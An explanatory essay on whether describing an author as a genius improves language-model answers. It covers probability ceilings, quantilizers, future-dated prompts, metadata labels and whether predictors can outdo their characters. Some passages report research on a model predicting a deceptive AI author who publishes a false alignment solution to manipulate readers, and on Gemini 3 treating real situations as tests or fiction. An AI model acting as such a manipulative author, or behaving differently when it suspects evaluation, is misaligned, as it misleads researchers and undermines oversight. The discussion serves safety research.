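Suppose a trillion texts contain a certain question, and only a thousand of them, or one in a billion, give a brilliant answer. Suppose also that a billion of the texts, or one in a thousand, describe their author as a genius. Even if all thousand brilliant answers are in those billion texts, the description raises the probability of a brilliant answer to only one in a million.

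Repeated sampling also explains the limit. Suppose the description appears in one in a thousand texts that ask the question. A user could imitate its effect by sampling texts that ask the question and keeping only those with the description, which would take a thousand samples on average for each one kept. The description therefore can't make an answer more likely than the expected number of times that answer would appear in a thousand plain samples. If an answer has a one-in-a-billion chance per sample, the description can raise that to at most one in a million.

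The limit is very loose for rare descriptions. If only one text in a billion contains the description, the inequality allows the description to raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1. Jane's description, with her hypercomputer and her benevolence, is surely rarer than that. In the earlier example of mathematicians and students, the line introducing a mathematician appeared above 3.9% of the answers, and 45.5% of all answers were right. Dividing 45.5% by 3.9% gives nearly 12, and since no probability can exceed 1, the inequality doesn't limit how likely a right answer is after that line.

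Without the inequality, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect:

$$P(a \mid q, d) \;=\; P(a \mid q) \times \frac{P(d \mid a, q)}{P(d \mid q)} .$$

The fraction compares how often the description appears above this answer with how often it appears above all answers. The mathematician line appeared above 7.1% of the right answers and 3.9% of all answers, so it raised the chance of a right answer by a factor of about 1.8, from 45.5% to 82%. If a description is equally common above right and wrong answers, the fraction is 1 and the description has no effect on accuracy, however rare it is. If it is more common above wrong answers, as Nardo expects for Jane, accuracy falls. Reaching the ceiling would require the description to appear above every right answer, and no real form of praise comes close to that.

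A rare prompt can still be powerful if it is rare because it contains information about the problem, like the earlier prompt that gave away the integral. But "9000 IQ" is rare because it is unrealistic, so it mostly serves as evidence that the text is fiction.

In the inequality, $P(a \mid q)$ is the answer's probability averaged over every setting in which the question might appear, including settings with descriptions. For an ideal predictor that receives the question as an excerpt from an unknown text, this is also its default performance. A real model may treat a question at the very start of a prompt as a special case, in which case an experimenter can't simply use the measured default score as $P(a \mid q)$. A developer can also train a model to respond to a particular phrase in a way that no natural text would justify, as with the hidden chess engine. The inequality doesn't cover the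 effects of such training, because it limits only what ordinary prediction can get from a description.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed an AI design with the same kind of built-in ceiling. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the design addresses the danger of an agent that always takes the action that scores highest on an imperfect measure. MIRI's example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

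Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by their score, keeps, for example, the top 10%, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities. It scores higher than a typical human but mostly takes actions that a human might have taken.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer takes an action $a$ with probability at most $D(a)/r$, where $D(a)$ is the action's probability in the original distribution and $r$ is the fraction of the distribution kept. If $r$ is 10%, an action that humans take once in a million occasions would come up at most once in a hundred thousand. MIRI reports that the expected cost of relying on this quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of relying on the original distribution,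 or 100 times if it keeps only the top 1%.

This is the same inequality as the one for descriptions, written with different letters. Both cases involve keeping part of a distribution and dividing the probabilities in that part by their total, so that they add to 1. No outcome's probability can grow by more than a factor of one over that total.

A quantilizer selects actions by their score, whereas a description selects texts that contain its words, and these may be no better than the texts it leaves out. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that if no action may become more than a fixed number of times as likely, keeping the top-scoring slice raises the expected score the most. So for an ideal predictor, a description that fits one in a thousand texts can at best select the top thousandth, by quality, of the answers the predictor would give without it.

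No known phrase selects good answers that well. But a user who can check answers can get similar results without such a phrase. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that drawing several actions and keeping the best is simpler than building a quantilizer and almost as good. Drawing a thousand samples from a plain prompt and choosing among them with a reliable checker would get about as much from the model as the best possible description of one-in-a-thousand rarity, but would take a thousand times the computation.

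Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a car has to drive out of a valley, but the score rewards only being far to the right. A system trained to maximise that score stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In another, a simulated robot should hop forward, but the score rewards leaning forward, so the system leaned over and fell. In the third, a pinball game, the system trapped the ball between two bumpers, which scored well but was a trick Carey had decided to penalise.

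The quantilizers learned from the human games that scored highest on the faulty measure, and they beat the maximising systems on the real goal in all three cases. Compared with a system that imitated all the human games, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% did much better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball. Mild selection on a faulty measure is therefore safer than extreme selection, but may still be worse than none. The best degree of selection also varies, since the strictest quantilizer did best at hopping. A user choosing between "a competent mathematician" and "one of the best mathematicians alive" faces the same uncertainty and can settle it only by trial and error.

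The guarantees of quantilizers also depend heavily on the starting distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Carey adds that they lose their guarantee when the score omits a part of the goal that has no upper limit.

### Models that no longer mirror the internet

Nardo's argument assumes a model that continues a prompt the way text on the internet would continue, but most people use post-trained models. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes answers that people rate highly more likely. Several readers of Nardo's post thought that this would make a model less likely to continue a prompt as fiction. One suggested that training on enough conversations with helpful assistants would lead a model to treat these as a separate kind of text, in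 which the usual plot twists don't happen. Another argued that a model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing before it can infer which character is speaking, and that RLHF in effect adds a new genre in which a person talks to an AI system. Nardo replied that a model trained with RLHF is still a simulator of the sort described in the post.

Suppose post-training raises the expected share of sincere text from 70% to 99.9%, and the other invented numbers stay the same. Expected accuracy is then 80% for an IQ of 130, 88% for 160 and 69% for 9000. Describing the character as having an IQ of 160 now helps, where before it backfired. An IQ of 9000 still does harm, because its evidence of 1,000 to 1 for fiction almost cancels the prior odds of 999 to 1 for sincerity. On these assumptions, post-training moves the peak towards stronger praise, but accuracy still falls beyond it.

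Post-training could also change how a model interprets the description. In many training examples, an instruction assigns a role, and a good answer follows whatever the role is. A model could learn from these to treat "You are the greatest mathematician in history" as a request for careful mathematics, and stop using it as a clue to whether the text is fiction. In Jane's example, all the likelihood ratios would become 1 to 1. Her description would then neither help nor hurt, and she would do about as well as the character with an IQ of 160.

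The ceiling from the previous sections doesn't carry over from a base model to its post-trained successor either. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that modern RLHF includes a term that discourages the model from moving too far from its starting probabilities. Because this term is a penalty rather than a fixed cap, training can still make a formerly rare answer common if people rate it highly enough, which would change the model's default performance.

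### Dividing the text into characters

Nardo raises a different objection in a later post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023), conceding that there is no unique way to split a model's predictions into separate characters or stories. In the post's example, a prompt says that Alice tossed a coin 100 times, and the model has to write the results. Suppose the model treats nearly all sequences as equally likely but gives extra probability to two of them, say all heads and all tails.

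One could describe the model as simulating a mixture of three coins, one fair and two that always land the same way. One could also describe it as simulating a single strange coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time, or an enormous number of coins that each always produce one particular sequence. All three descriptions give identical predictions. Nardo concludes that, without a rule for choosing between them, the theory that models simulate characters is ill-defined, trivial or arbitrary.

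The post considers choosing whichever division is most useful to people. By that standard, if historians of the late Roman Republic are the best at predicting how a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero will continue, it makes sense to say the model is simulating Caesar and Cicero. Nardo thinks this is good advice about whom to consult, but wants a rule based on the model's own structure. He hopes to adapt one from quantum mechanics, where physicists face a similar problem, but the post doesn't give the rule.

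The objection barely affects the arithmetic. The training data could be divided by website or by century instead of into sincere text and fiction. Any division with the right proportions gives the same expected accuracy for a given description, because that accuracy is the share of texts with the description that also have a right answer. The ceiling on descriptions can also be stated without referring to characters.

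Predicting the effect of a new description is harder. Almost no text contains the exact words used about Jane, so there is no share to look up, and we have to judge what she resembles. She will do badly if she resembles a character in a bad novel, but well if she resembles an even smarter version of a person with a high IQ.

### Extending the trend instead

A neural network learns general patterns rather than a separate accuracy for each IQ. One pattern in the training text may be that answers improve as the stated IQ goes up. A network that learned this trend from IQs between 80 and 160 might extend it to 9000 and produce the best answers it can, rather than treating the prompt as fiction.

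Such a network would still be limited to its best prompted performance, but it would not do worse for Jane than for Alice, so Nardo's prediction would be wrong.

Going by the invented numbers, an ideal predictor wouldn't behave like this. In the table, the sincere accuracy for an IQ of 9000 is 88%, the same as for 160. Extending the trend would raise it, but even at 100% the character's expected accuracy would stay at 50%, because only 0.2% of the weight is on sincere text. The trend could make a real difference only if the network failed to use the evidence that the text is fiction. That seems unlikely for a large base model, which was trained to predict a great deal of fiction. It is more likely for a small model, or for a post-trained one that no longer uses role descriptions to infer genre.

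The effect of a label also depends on how accurately people have used it. People who write about IQ exaggerate and joke, so a high number can be a sign of either, as well as of intelligence. The ratings in chess transcripts come from game results, so an unusually high one is much less likely to be made up. If a model extrapolates a trend for any label, it would most plausibly do so for labels like these ratings.

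Readers of Nardo's post disagreed about whether a model could follow a trend beyond the human range. One warned that a model trained on text that describes a character as superhuman, but never shows any superhuman work, learns only about characters who claim to be superhuman. Another thought a powerful enough model could probably reach superhuman behaviour by combining things it had already seen. Prompts that pretend to come from the future raise the same difficulty, since the training data contains plenty of text presented as coming from 2150, but all of it was written earlier.

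## Asking for work that no known author could have written

A prompt can also describe a situation in which good work would exist, without mentioning the author's talent. Instead of introducing Jane, a user could type the name of a mathematics journal, a date in 2050 and the title of a paper that proves a famous conjecture, and let the model continue. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposed using language models this way to get research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. One of its examples is to ask for what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, in 2050.

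They treat such a prompt as evidence about the state of the world as well as about who is writing. If a prompt contains a researcher's plan for a project followed by the first lines of her report a year later, a good prediction of the rest depends on what she found in between. The model would have to do some of her research to predict her report.

A user still can't vouch for the 2050 proof from inside the prompt, any more than for Jane's IQ.

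### Trials with titles and dates

Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-3.5, a post-trained model from OpenAI, at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. They first gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there is no single solution, then described what an approach should include. This was quite a good prediction, since anyone who used that title at the time would have had no solution to offer.

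Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. This time the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presents a full solution. The introduction promises principles and strategies but doesn't give any, so the label changed what the text claimed, with no sign that it improved the research. Hubinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether this was the model's best attempt. Each text was a single output from their first try, and the label didn't seem to work on the base model. An earlier draft used a future date instead of the ARC label, but they removed that example after further tests left them unsure whether the date had any effect.

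In those tests, Hubinger and colleagues asked another GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date, even if nothing in the text hinted at the year. But its judgments were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and one about the Democrats' success in midterm elections in years without midterms. When told to write from the future, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for its own present. They tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

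Newer models also use verb tenses as if the present were near the end of their training data. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the first year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". For 13 base models, that year was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. They then told models that it was some other year. When asked for the current year, the models gave the new one for 94.6% of the 351 years tested, but the year implied by their verbs moved to the new one in only 1.7% of cases. The test covers verbs and not the quality of research, but it gives reason to doubt that a future date in the prompt makes a model work out what people will know by then.

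Gemini 3, a Google model with training data through 2024, had trouble accepting real dates. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and accepted the year only once it could search online. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes reasoning in which the model, while editing a nonfiction newsletter, decided to treat it as "a purely fictional scenario". *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives examples from early 2026 in which the model took search results for satire, a simulation or a test.

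These are anecdotes about one model, but they suggest that a forum post from 2050 would have little chance of passing as real. This may not matter much for a post-trained model, since Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of reasoning that treated the situation as hypothetical.

### The plausible-author limit

Suppose a model has learned enough from millions of medical records to recognise a disease from a blood test that no doctor can interpret. If a user asks the model to continue a doctor's notes on the test, and it predicts accurately, it will write that the results are unclear, because that is what the doctor would write. Describing her in the prompt as the best doctor alive doesn't help, since even the best doctor can't interpret the test.

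Hubinger and colleagues see this as a basic limit on getting work out of a predictor. Even if a model can do a task at a superhuman level, prompts about the present won't bring that out if nobody today could plausibly do the task that well. This is one reason to ask about the future, when somebody might be able to interpret the test. But a model that has seen no text from the future may instead imagine an altered present that fits the prompt, and then the limit applies again.

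The limit applies to what an accurate predictor will produce when given a description of an author. Other methods can get past it. The chess transformer sometimes outperformed every player in its data, and its play didn't depend on there being a plausible author that good. Post-training can reward the right diagnosis regardless of who would have written it. So a model may have a latent skill that no description of an author can elicit.

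### Breakthrough, parody or machine

A user can still write a prompt that says work beyond any known author has already appeared. The model then has to assign probabilities to the possible explanations. People may have made a real breakthrough, the text may be a parody, a novel or a false claim, like the genius with an IQ of 9000, or an AI system may have written the work.

The most likely explanation for a piece of work depends on the state of technology as well as on the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, exceptional people would most likely have played it, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have been a computer.

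They expect that users can rule out parody by adding more observations to the prompt. For example, it could show that the text stayed online for several days, that it wasn't posted on April Fools' Day, and that known researchers signed endorsements of it. This solves only part of the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that for every real human solution published under a given title, there are two solutions by AI systems and 10,000 parodies and false claims, and that the added observations are 100,000 times as likely to accompany a solution that works as one that doesn't.

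| Prompt | Parody or false claim | Human breakthrough | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Title and added observations | 3% | 32% | 65% |
| The same, for a problem that people are ten times less likely to solve | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% |

The observations nearly rule out parody, but they fit a human author and an AI author equally well, so the odds between those two stay at two to one. In the bottom row, the user asks for something harder. This makes a human author less likely and leaves the AI author's weight unchanged, so the model mostly predicts what an AI system would write.

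A chess program only tries to win, but an AI system that publishes research could have other aims, and the prompt doesn't specify them. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that would publish a false solution to the alignment problem to manipulate its readers. A model predicting such an author would write its best guess at the manipulative text. They point out that this would be dangerous even if the model weren't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would.

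The simulated author's skill comes from the model, so if a user asks for superhuman work, the model may imitate the aims of an imagined AI system but lack its abilities.

One of their trials hints that GPT-3.5 already treated AIs as possible authors. Given the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland essay that ended "This article was written by an AI writer." When asked for the author right after the title, before it had written any essay, it answered "Sophia", so it may have inferred the AI author from its own prose. This evidence is weak because post-training may have taught the model to call itself an AI system, and Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot.

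Hubinger and colleagues also consider prompts that describe a world with less AI. The prompt might include news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that a nuclear war has set back civilisation but left enough alignment researchers alive to carry on. This makes new AI systems less likely, but it doesn't rule out one that already exists and is faking the news. If the model assigns a 1% chance to that possibility, a prompt describing a scenario to which it assigns a much lower chance will mostly lead it to predict what the faking system would write. Training only on older text would lower the chance of this, but would leave out everything people have written since.

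### What the proposed repairs assume

Some fixes have to be made during training. Developers could label every document with its true date and web address, so that a user can later ask for a document with a 2050 date and a reputable address. Like the special marker for true text that a reader suggested to Nardo, these labels would appear in training only where the developers put them. This works only if the training labels are accurate and the model can extend their meaning to dates it has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit to never mislabelling training data, though they think users could still type false labels afterwards.

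In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested source labels. They trained base models with a web address in front of each document for the first 90% of training, and without addresses for the rest. They then put different addresses in front of test questions, with no solved examples. The scores below are percentages for a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

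| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| A 4chan message board | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| factmonster.com, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia site helped on all four tests, and the message board, known for offensive posts, hurt on all four. This is good evidence that a model can learn to adjust its accuracy to a source. Part of the trivia site's gain may come from showing that a quiz answer comes next, as the bare labels did in the translation test. Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable address for each of ten tests. With solved examples in the prompt, these addresses raised the average from 56.7 to 57.2 for the model trained with addresses, and from 55.7 to 55.8 for one trained without them. So a label that isn't in the training data can help a little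 if the model has learned what such labels mean.

A future date, such as 2050, is a harder case. Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled web addresses that labels help training mainly by grouping documents from the same source. No documents are labeled 2050, so the model would have to extrapolate from earlier years.

Labeling training text by quality may help less than labeling it by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of labels and found that web addresses made training more efficient, while scores for a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. That result concerns how fast a model learns, so a user might still be able to steer a model with a quality score. Labels can also make a model worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated from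 formal grammars and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden type from a short prompt, though they caught up when prompts were longer.

Researchers have put dates into training for years, and *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple method from 2022. But web pages are hard to date accurately. *DatedGPT* (2026) sorts pages by when a program collected them, and notes that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. If a model learned collection dates, a page labelled 2050 could be an old one that was still online.

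Another fix is to train the model on texts in the order people wrote them, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. A request for next week's research would then resemble its training. Hubinger and colleagues concede that most of these predictions would look only a very short time ahead, and that skill at them may not extend to predicting decades ahead.

Several groups have since built models with strict date limits on their training data, mostly to keep later knowledge out. *DatedGPT* describes twelve, with data ending in successive years from 2013 to 2024, and *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists a series called ChronoGPT that goes back to 1999. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combined models trained on separate two-year periods and switched off any whose period ended after the date of the question. This cut errors caused by future knowledge by up to 15%. An experimenter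 could use series like these to test the 2050 idea fairly, by asking a model with data up to 2013 for research from 2023 and comparing the result with what people published. The DatedGPT and ChronoGPT models have only about 1.5 billion parameters, though, and would probably write poor research whatever date the prompt gave.

*Time-R1* (2025) comes closer to training a model to predict the future. Its developers rewarded a model whose knowledge ended in 2023 for working out when events in 2024 news stories took place. However, the model received each story's headline and summary and only had to supply the date, whereas someone who asks for a proof from 2050 wants the model to produce the proof itself.

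Developers could also filter the training data to remove whatever makes the wanted work seem impossible, such as every statement that nobody has solved the problem. This assumes that the model won't notice the gap and learn to predict the filter. Or they might remove all text by AI systems, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a single AI text that the filter missed would contradict that rule, and an AI system could get its ideas into the data by persuading people to write them down.

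Removing AI text has also become less practical, because developers now produce some of it on purpose. *DatedGPT* used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to turn old web pages into questions and answers for post-training. To keep newer knowledge out, it restricted DeepSeek to content from the page and a fixed list of function words, such as "the" and "of".

### When AI systems are among the plausible authors

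As more good AI work gets into the training data, the plausible-author limit should rise. A model trained on excellent proofs by AI systems doesn't need to simulate a mathematician from 2050 to write another, because an AI system is already a plausible author. But the AI authors in a model's training data are mostly its predecessors, so the label "written by an AI system" could lower the quality of a new model's work by leading it to imitate the dull essays AI systems wrote in 2023.

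The risk of an author with unknown aims has also changed, since the Assistant that developers create in post-training is an AI character. Evan Hubinger returned to the subject in his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, arguing that a weak model can try to write as a superintelligent AI but will do it badly. Developers who reward a weak model for good results therefore tend to select less ambitious characters, with traits from fiction about AI. A stronger model can play the superintelligent character well enough to be rewarded, and the character's aims then depend on how the model predicts real superintelligent systems would behave, which could be benevolently or deceptively.

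Hubinger offers no experiment for this prediction about training. He thinks most of the badly behaved characters found so far are of the fictional sort and easy to detect. He also thinks one claim from 2023 has held up well, that training a model purely to predict text produces a predictor without goals of its own. He now puts the chance of a catastrophe from that stage of training at 1–5%, down from 5–10%.

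Critics of the 2023 proposal have mostly attacked its usefulness. They argue that a company can get more out of a given model with ordinary post-training than with carefully chosen scenarios, so a company that relied on scenarios would have to wait for a larger model to get equally useful work. The larger model would be more dangerous, which defeats the purpose. Defenders reply that companies will build the larger models anyway, and that these will bring the danger of predicting a deceptive AI author. For someone who only wants better answers, the critics' point is hard to rebut, because post-training can reward good work directly, without a story about who wrote it.

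Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for less. They hope that careful prompts can safely get a model to do anything a group of very capable people could do in about five years, but not more, because the likely author of anything beyond that is an AI system. They suggest listing scenarios from likely to unlikely, measuring the model's work under each, and stopping when it no longer improves. In their view, asking for more than a model can do will often still bring out its best work, but adds risk for no benefit, whereas Nardo would expect the work to get worse. Neither offers measurements. The procedure also requires scoring the work, which is easy for a maths test with an answer key but very hard for a solution to an open research problem.

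## Whether a weaker mind can reproduce a stronger one's choices

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a mind more intelligent than any human. The editor John Campbell told him in a rejection letter that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an online article that quotes the letter, concludes that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* gives much the same rule for all fictional characters.

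A language model prompted to write as a superhuman mathematician has Vinge's problem, because the prompt gives only her name and reputation and the model has to produce the mathematics itself.

### The Deep Blue argument

Arbital, a website of explanations about maths and AI alignment, has a version of the rule that doesn't depend on fiction. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument goes as follows:

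1. Suppose a woman can predict Deep Blue's move in every position she meets.
2. She can then play chess by making, on each turn, the move she predicts.
3. Anyone who always makes Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves.

By the same reasoning, when a model writes a champion's moves, the character plays no better than the model can. If the model gets all the moves right, it can play at champion level, even if it plays badly when the prompt doesn't mention a champion. If it gets some wrong, the character is making moves that the champion wouldn't make.

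The argument fails for very simple games. Anyone who has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly will do as well as a superintelligence would.

A reader of Arbital's article objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pen and paper and so predict every move. This is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who took a minute over each would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The person would also need a copy of the program, which contains most of the chess skill. The argument therefore holds only if the predictor has limited time and no outside help. Best prompted performance already includes these conditions, because it holds computation and tools fixed.

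### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still be almost certain that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that as a chess program improves, its programmers become surer of the result and less sure of its next move.

This explains why a model can describe a genius much more easily than it can do her work. It can write "Jane won in 40 moves" by predicting only the result, but it needs skill at chess to produce her 23rd move. Similarly, when Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a full solution to the alignment problem, it could write that the report contained one but could not write the solution.

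Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose a novice is watching Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves. He has no idea which move it will choose, so he reasonably gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue chooses its move at random according to the novice's probabilities.

The novice now has exactly the same expectations about either player's next move, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength he missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

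A language model that samples from its predictions of a champion's moves works like RandomBlue. Its probabilities include its own uncertainty about what the champion would do, so sampling sometimes produces bad moves. Always taking the most likely move avoids the errors that sampling adds, which is partly how a model can outplay the players it learned from, but that move is still only the model's best guess at what the champion would play.

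Tom Shlomi, in a reply to a 2023 post by Yudkowsky, suggested that a model could learn to find chess moves that lead to a given result, because texts often give the outcome first. If a model learns from game records that name the winner before listing the moves, it has to find winning moves to predict well what follows "White wins". Shlomi thinks a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess this way. His most extreme example is text that lists a logic circuit's output before the input that produced it. A perfect predictor of such text could solve a very large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

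He doesn't expect a real model to do this, because training and architecture limit what a network can learn. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that the method would get far even in chess. A model trained on human games would learn what winning looks like in human games, and the chess engine Stockfish would beat it easily. The two disagree about how far such training could take a model, but in both accounts the words "White wins" only set a target, and the model has to find the moves that reach it.

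### Agreeing with a stronger player most of the time

A weaker player can often guess what a champion would do. Suppose she finds the champion's move in 95% of positions and plays a game in which she has to make 40 moves. If her chance is the same each time, and independent of the other moves, the probability that she matches the champion throughout is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13 .$$

She deviates twice in an average game, and plays a game without any deviation only about 13% of the time.

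That overstates the damage if most deviations are harmless. Many positions have two or three good moves, and the champion might have chosen any of them on another day. If only one deviation in five loses the game, her risk of a losing mistake is 1% per move, and she gets through 67% of games without making one.

On the other hand, the deviations probably aren't random. A decent club player knows the standard openings, recaptures pieces and gets out of check, so she may agree with the champion on most moves without having much of the champion's skill. The remaining 5% may include the few moves that decided the game. After a deviation, she may also reach a position that the champion would have avoided, where the champion's past games are less of a guide.

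*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains in accuracy at each step matter a great deal over a long task. If our player improves from 95% to 99%, her chance of matching all 40 moves rises from 13% to 67%. She has even odds of matching about 13 moves in a row at 95%, and nearly 70 at 99%. A model that seems almost as good as an expert when tested one step at a time may therefore be much worse over a whole game.

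A single false step usually ruins a proof, whereas a single bad move is less likely to lose a chess game. But a mathematician, unlike a chess player, can go back and correct the mistake before showing anyone the proof.

### A predictor can be abler than its characters

Although a model's capability limits how capable its characters can be, the model can be much more capable than the people it simulates. Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what somebody will write is often harder than writing it.

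His first example is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write such a line by picking 83 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,051. A model predicting the line is given 8,051 first and has to work out that 83 comes next. If the primes have hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for it to find them from their product.

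Much ordinary text has the same feature. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers might not have needed to run if they could have predicted the outcome. Someone who spends an hour writing a rap battle can revise each line, but the model has to predict each word as it comes.

A person can also make a slip in a sum without understanding why, but predicting the slip requires knowing both the sum and the person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a man known for his errors. If she correctly predicts his errors, she will make them on stage, but this doesn't show that she is as error-prone as he is.

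A strong chess player can impersonate a beginner by playing badly, but a beginner doesn't have the skill to impersonate a champion. Similarly, a model may perform badly because it is simulating a less skilled character, so a bad performance is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. A consistently good performance is strong evidence that the model has it.

Nardo makes a related argument in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. The text on the internet includes chess games between Stockfish engines. A person may have typed in the moves, but Stockfish chose them, so a model that predicts those games well enough has to play like Stockfish. More generally, text depends on what its writers observed as well as on the writers themselves.

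Nardo proposes a test of whether a model has learned superhuman chess. You tell the model that a game is between two Stockfish engines, give it the moves so far and play each move it predicts. This test applies the Deep Blue argument. The label "Stockfish" can elicit superhuman moves only if the model has already learned to find them in training, and Nardo explicitly leaves open whether the architecture of these models allows that.

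### What a hard training task doesn't tell you

Yudkowsky argues that human text doesn't limit how capable a model trained on it can become. He further concludes that GPT models are training for a task harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Several replies dispute this further conclusion.

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees that a predictor could become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he distinguishes between a model that thinks well in order to predict what a person would say and one that thinks well by predicting what a person would say. For example, to find out how a news story will end, you can ask a model to predict the ending directly or have it write out a person's reasoning about the ending step by step. If the second method works better, much of the model's useful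 ability comes from copying the reasoning steps people use.

Christiano thinks direct prediction benefits from the model having read far more news than any person and picked up patterns that nobody could put into words. For most economically valuable tasks, though, he expects copying human reasoning to be more useful. He thinks the balance between the two is an empirical question that can't be answered from the training task alone.

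He also doubts that the difficulty of the task means much. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult. GPT-4's predictions were also far from perfect, so we can infer little about GPT-4 from the difficulty of perfect prediction.

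Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, argues that humans face an equally hard task, since brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing so without error would require understanding everything in the observable universe. Kulveit notes that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and we learn almost nothing about them from the fact that the task is impossible. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also compares language models to humans, based on the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations.

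Kulveit focuses on how a system uses limited resources. Predicting somebody's random slips would take a lot of resources and gain very little. But the most efficient way to predict a person's regular errors may be to copy the process that produces them. A model that did this would resemble the man more than the actress, at least while predicting those errors.

Readers were still debating *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* when they reviewed its LessWrong copy a year or more later. One reviewer objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, not that a trained model is best described as a predictor rather than a simulator. Others defended a narrower reading, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. The main critic in that exchange accepted this claim, which is enough to refute the idea that models must stop at the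 level of the people who wrote their text.

Whether a particular model is more capable than its characters depends on what the network learned, which has to be measured. One reviewer called the whole question academic by 2024, because developers were by then training models on synthetic data and human ratings as well as human text. Those methods can give a model skills that no human author had.

### How much a model can work out in one step

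A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. When a prompt asks for an immediate answer, describing the speaker as a genius rather than a schoolboy can change what those layers compute, but it can't add more layers.

This is no handicap for the many questions that take few steps to answer, such as recalling the capital of France. Other problems need a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one most blanks can't be filled until others are, so extra helpers are of little use.

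*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem of the second sort. In its everyday version, the model receives a list of rotations of an object and has to give the object's final orientation. There are 60 possible orientations, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

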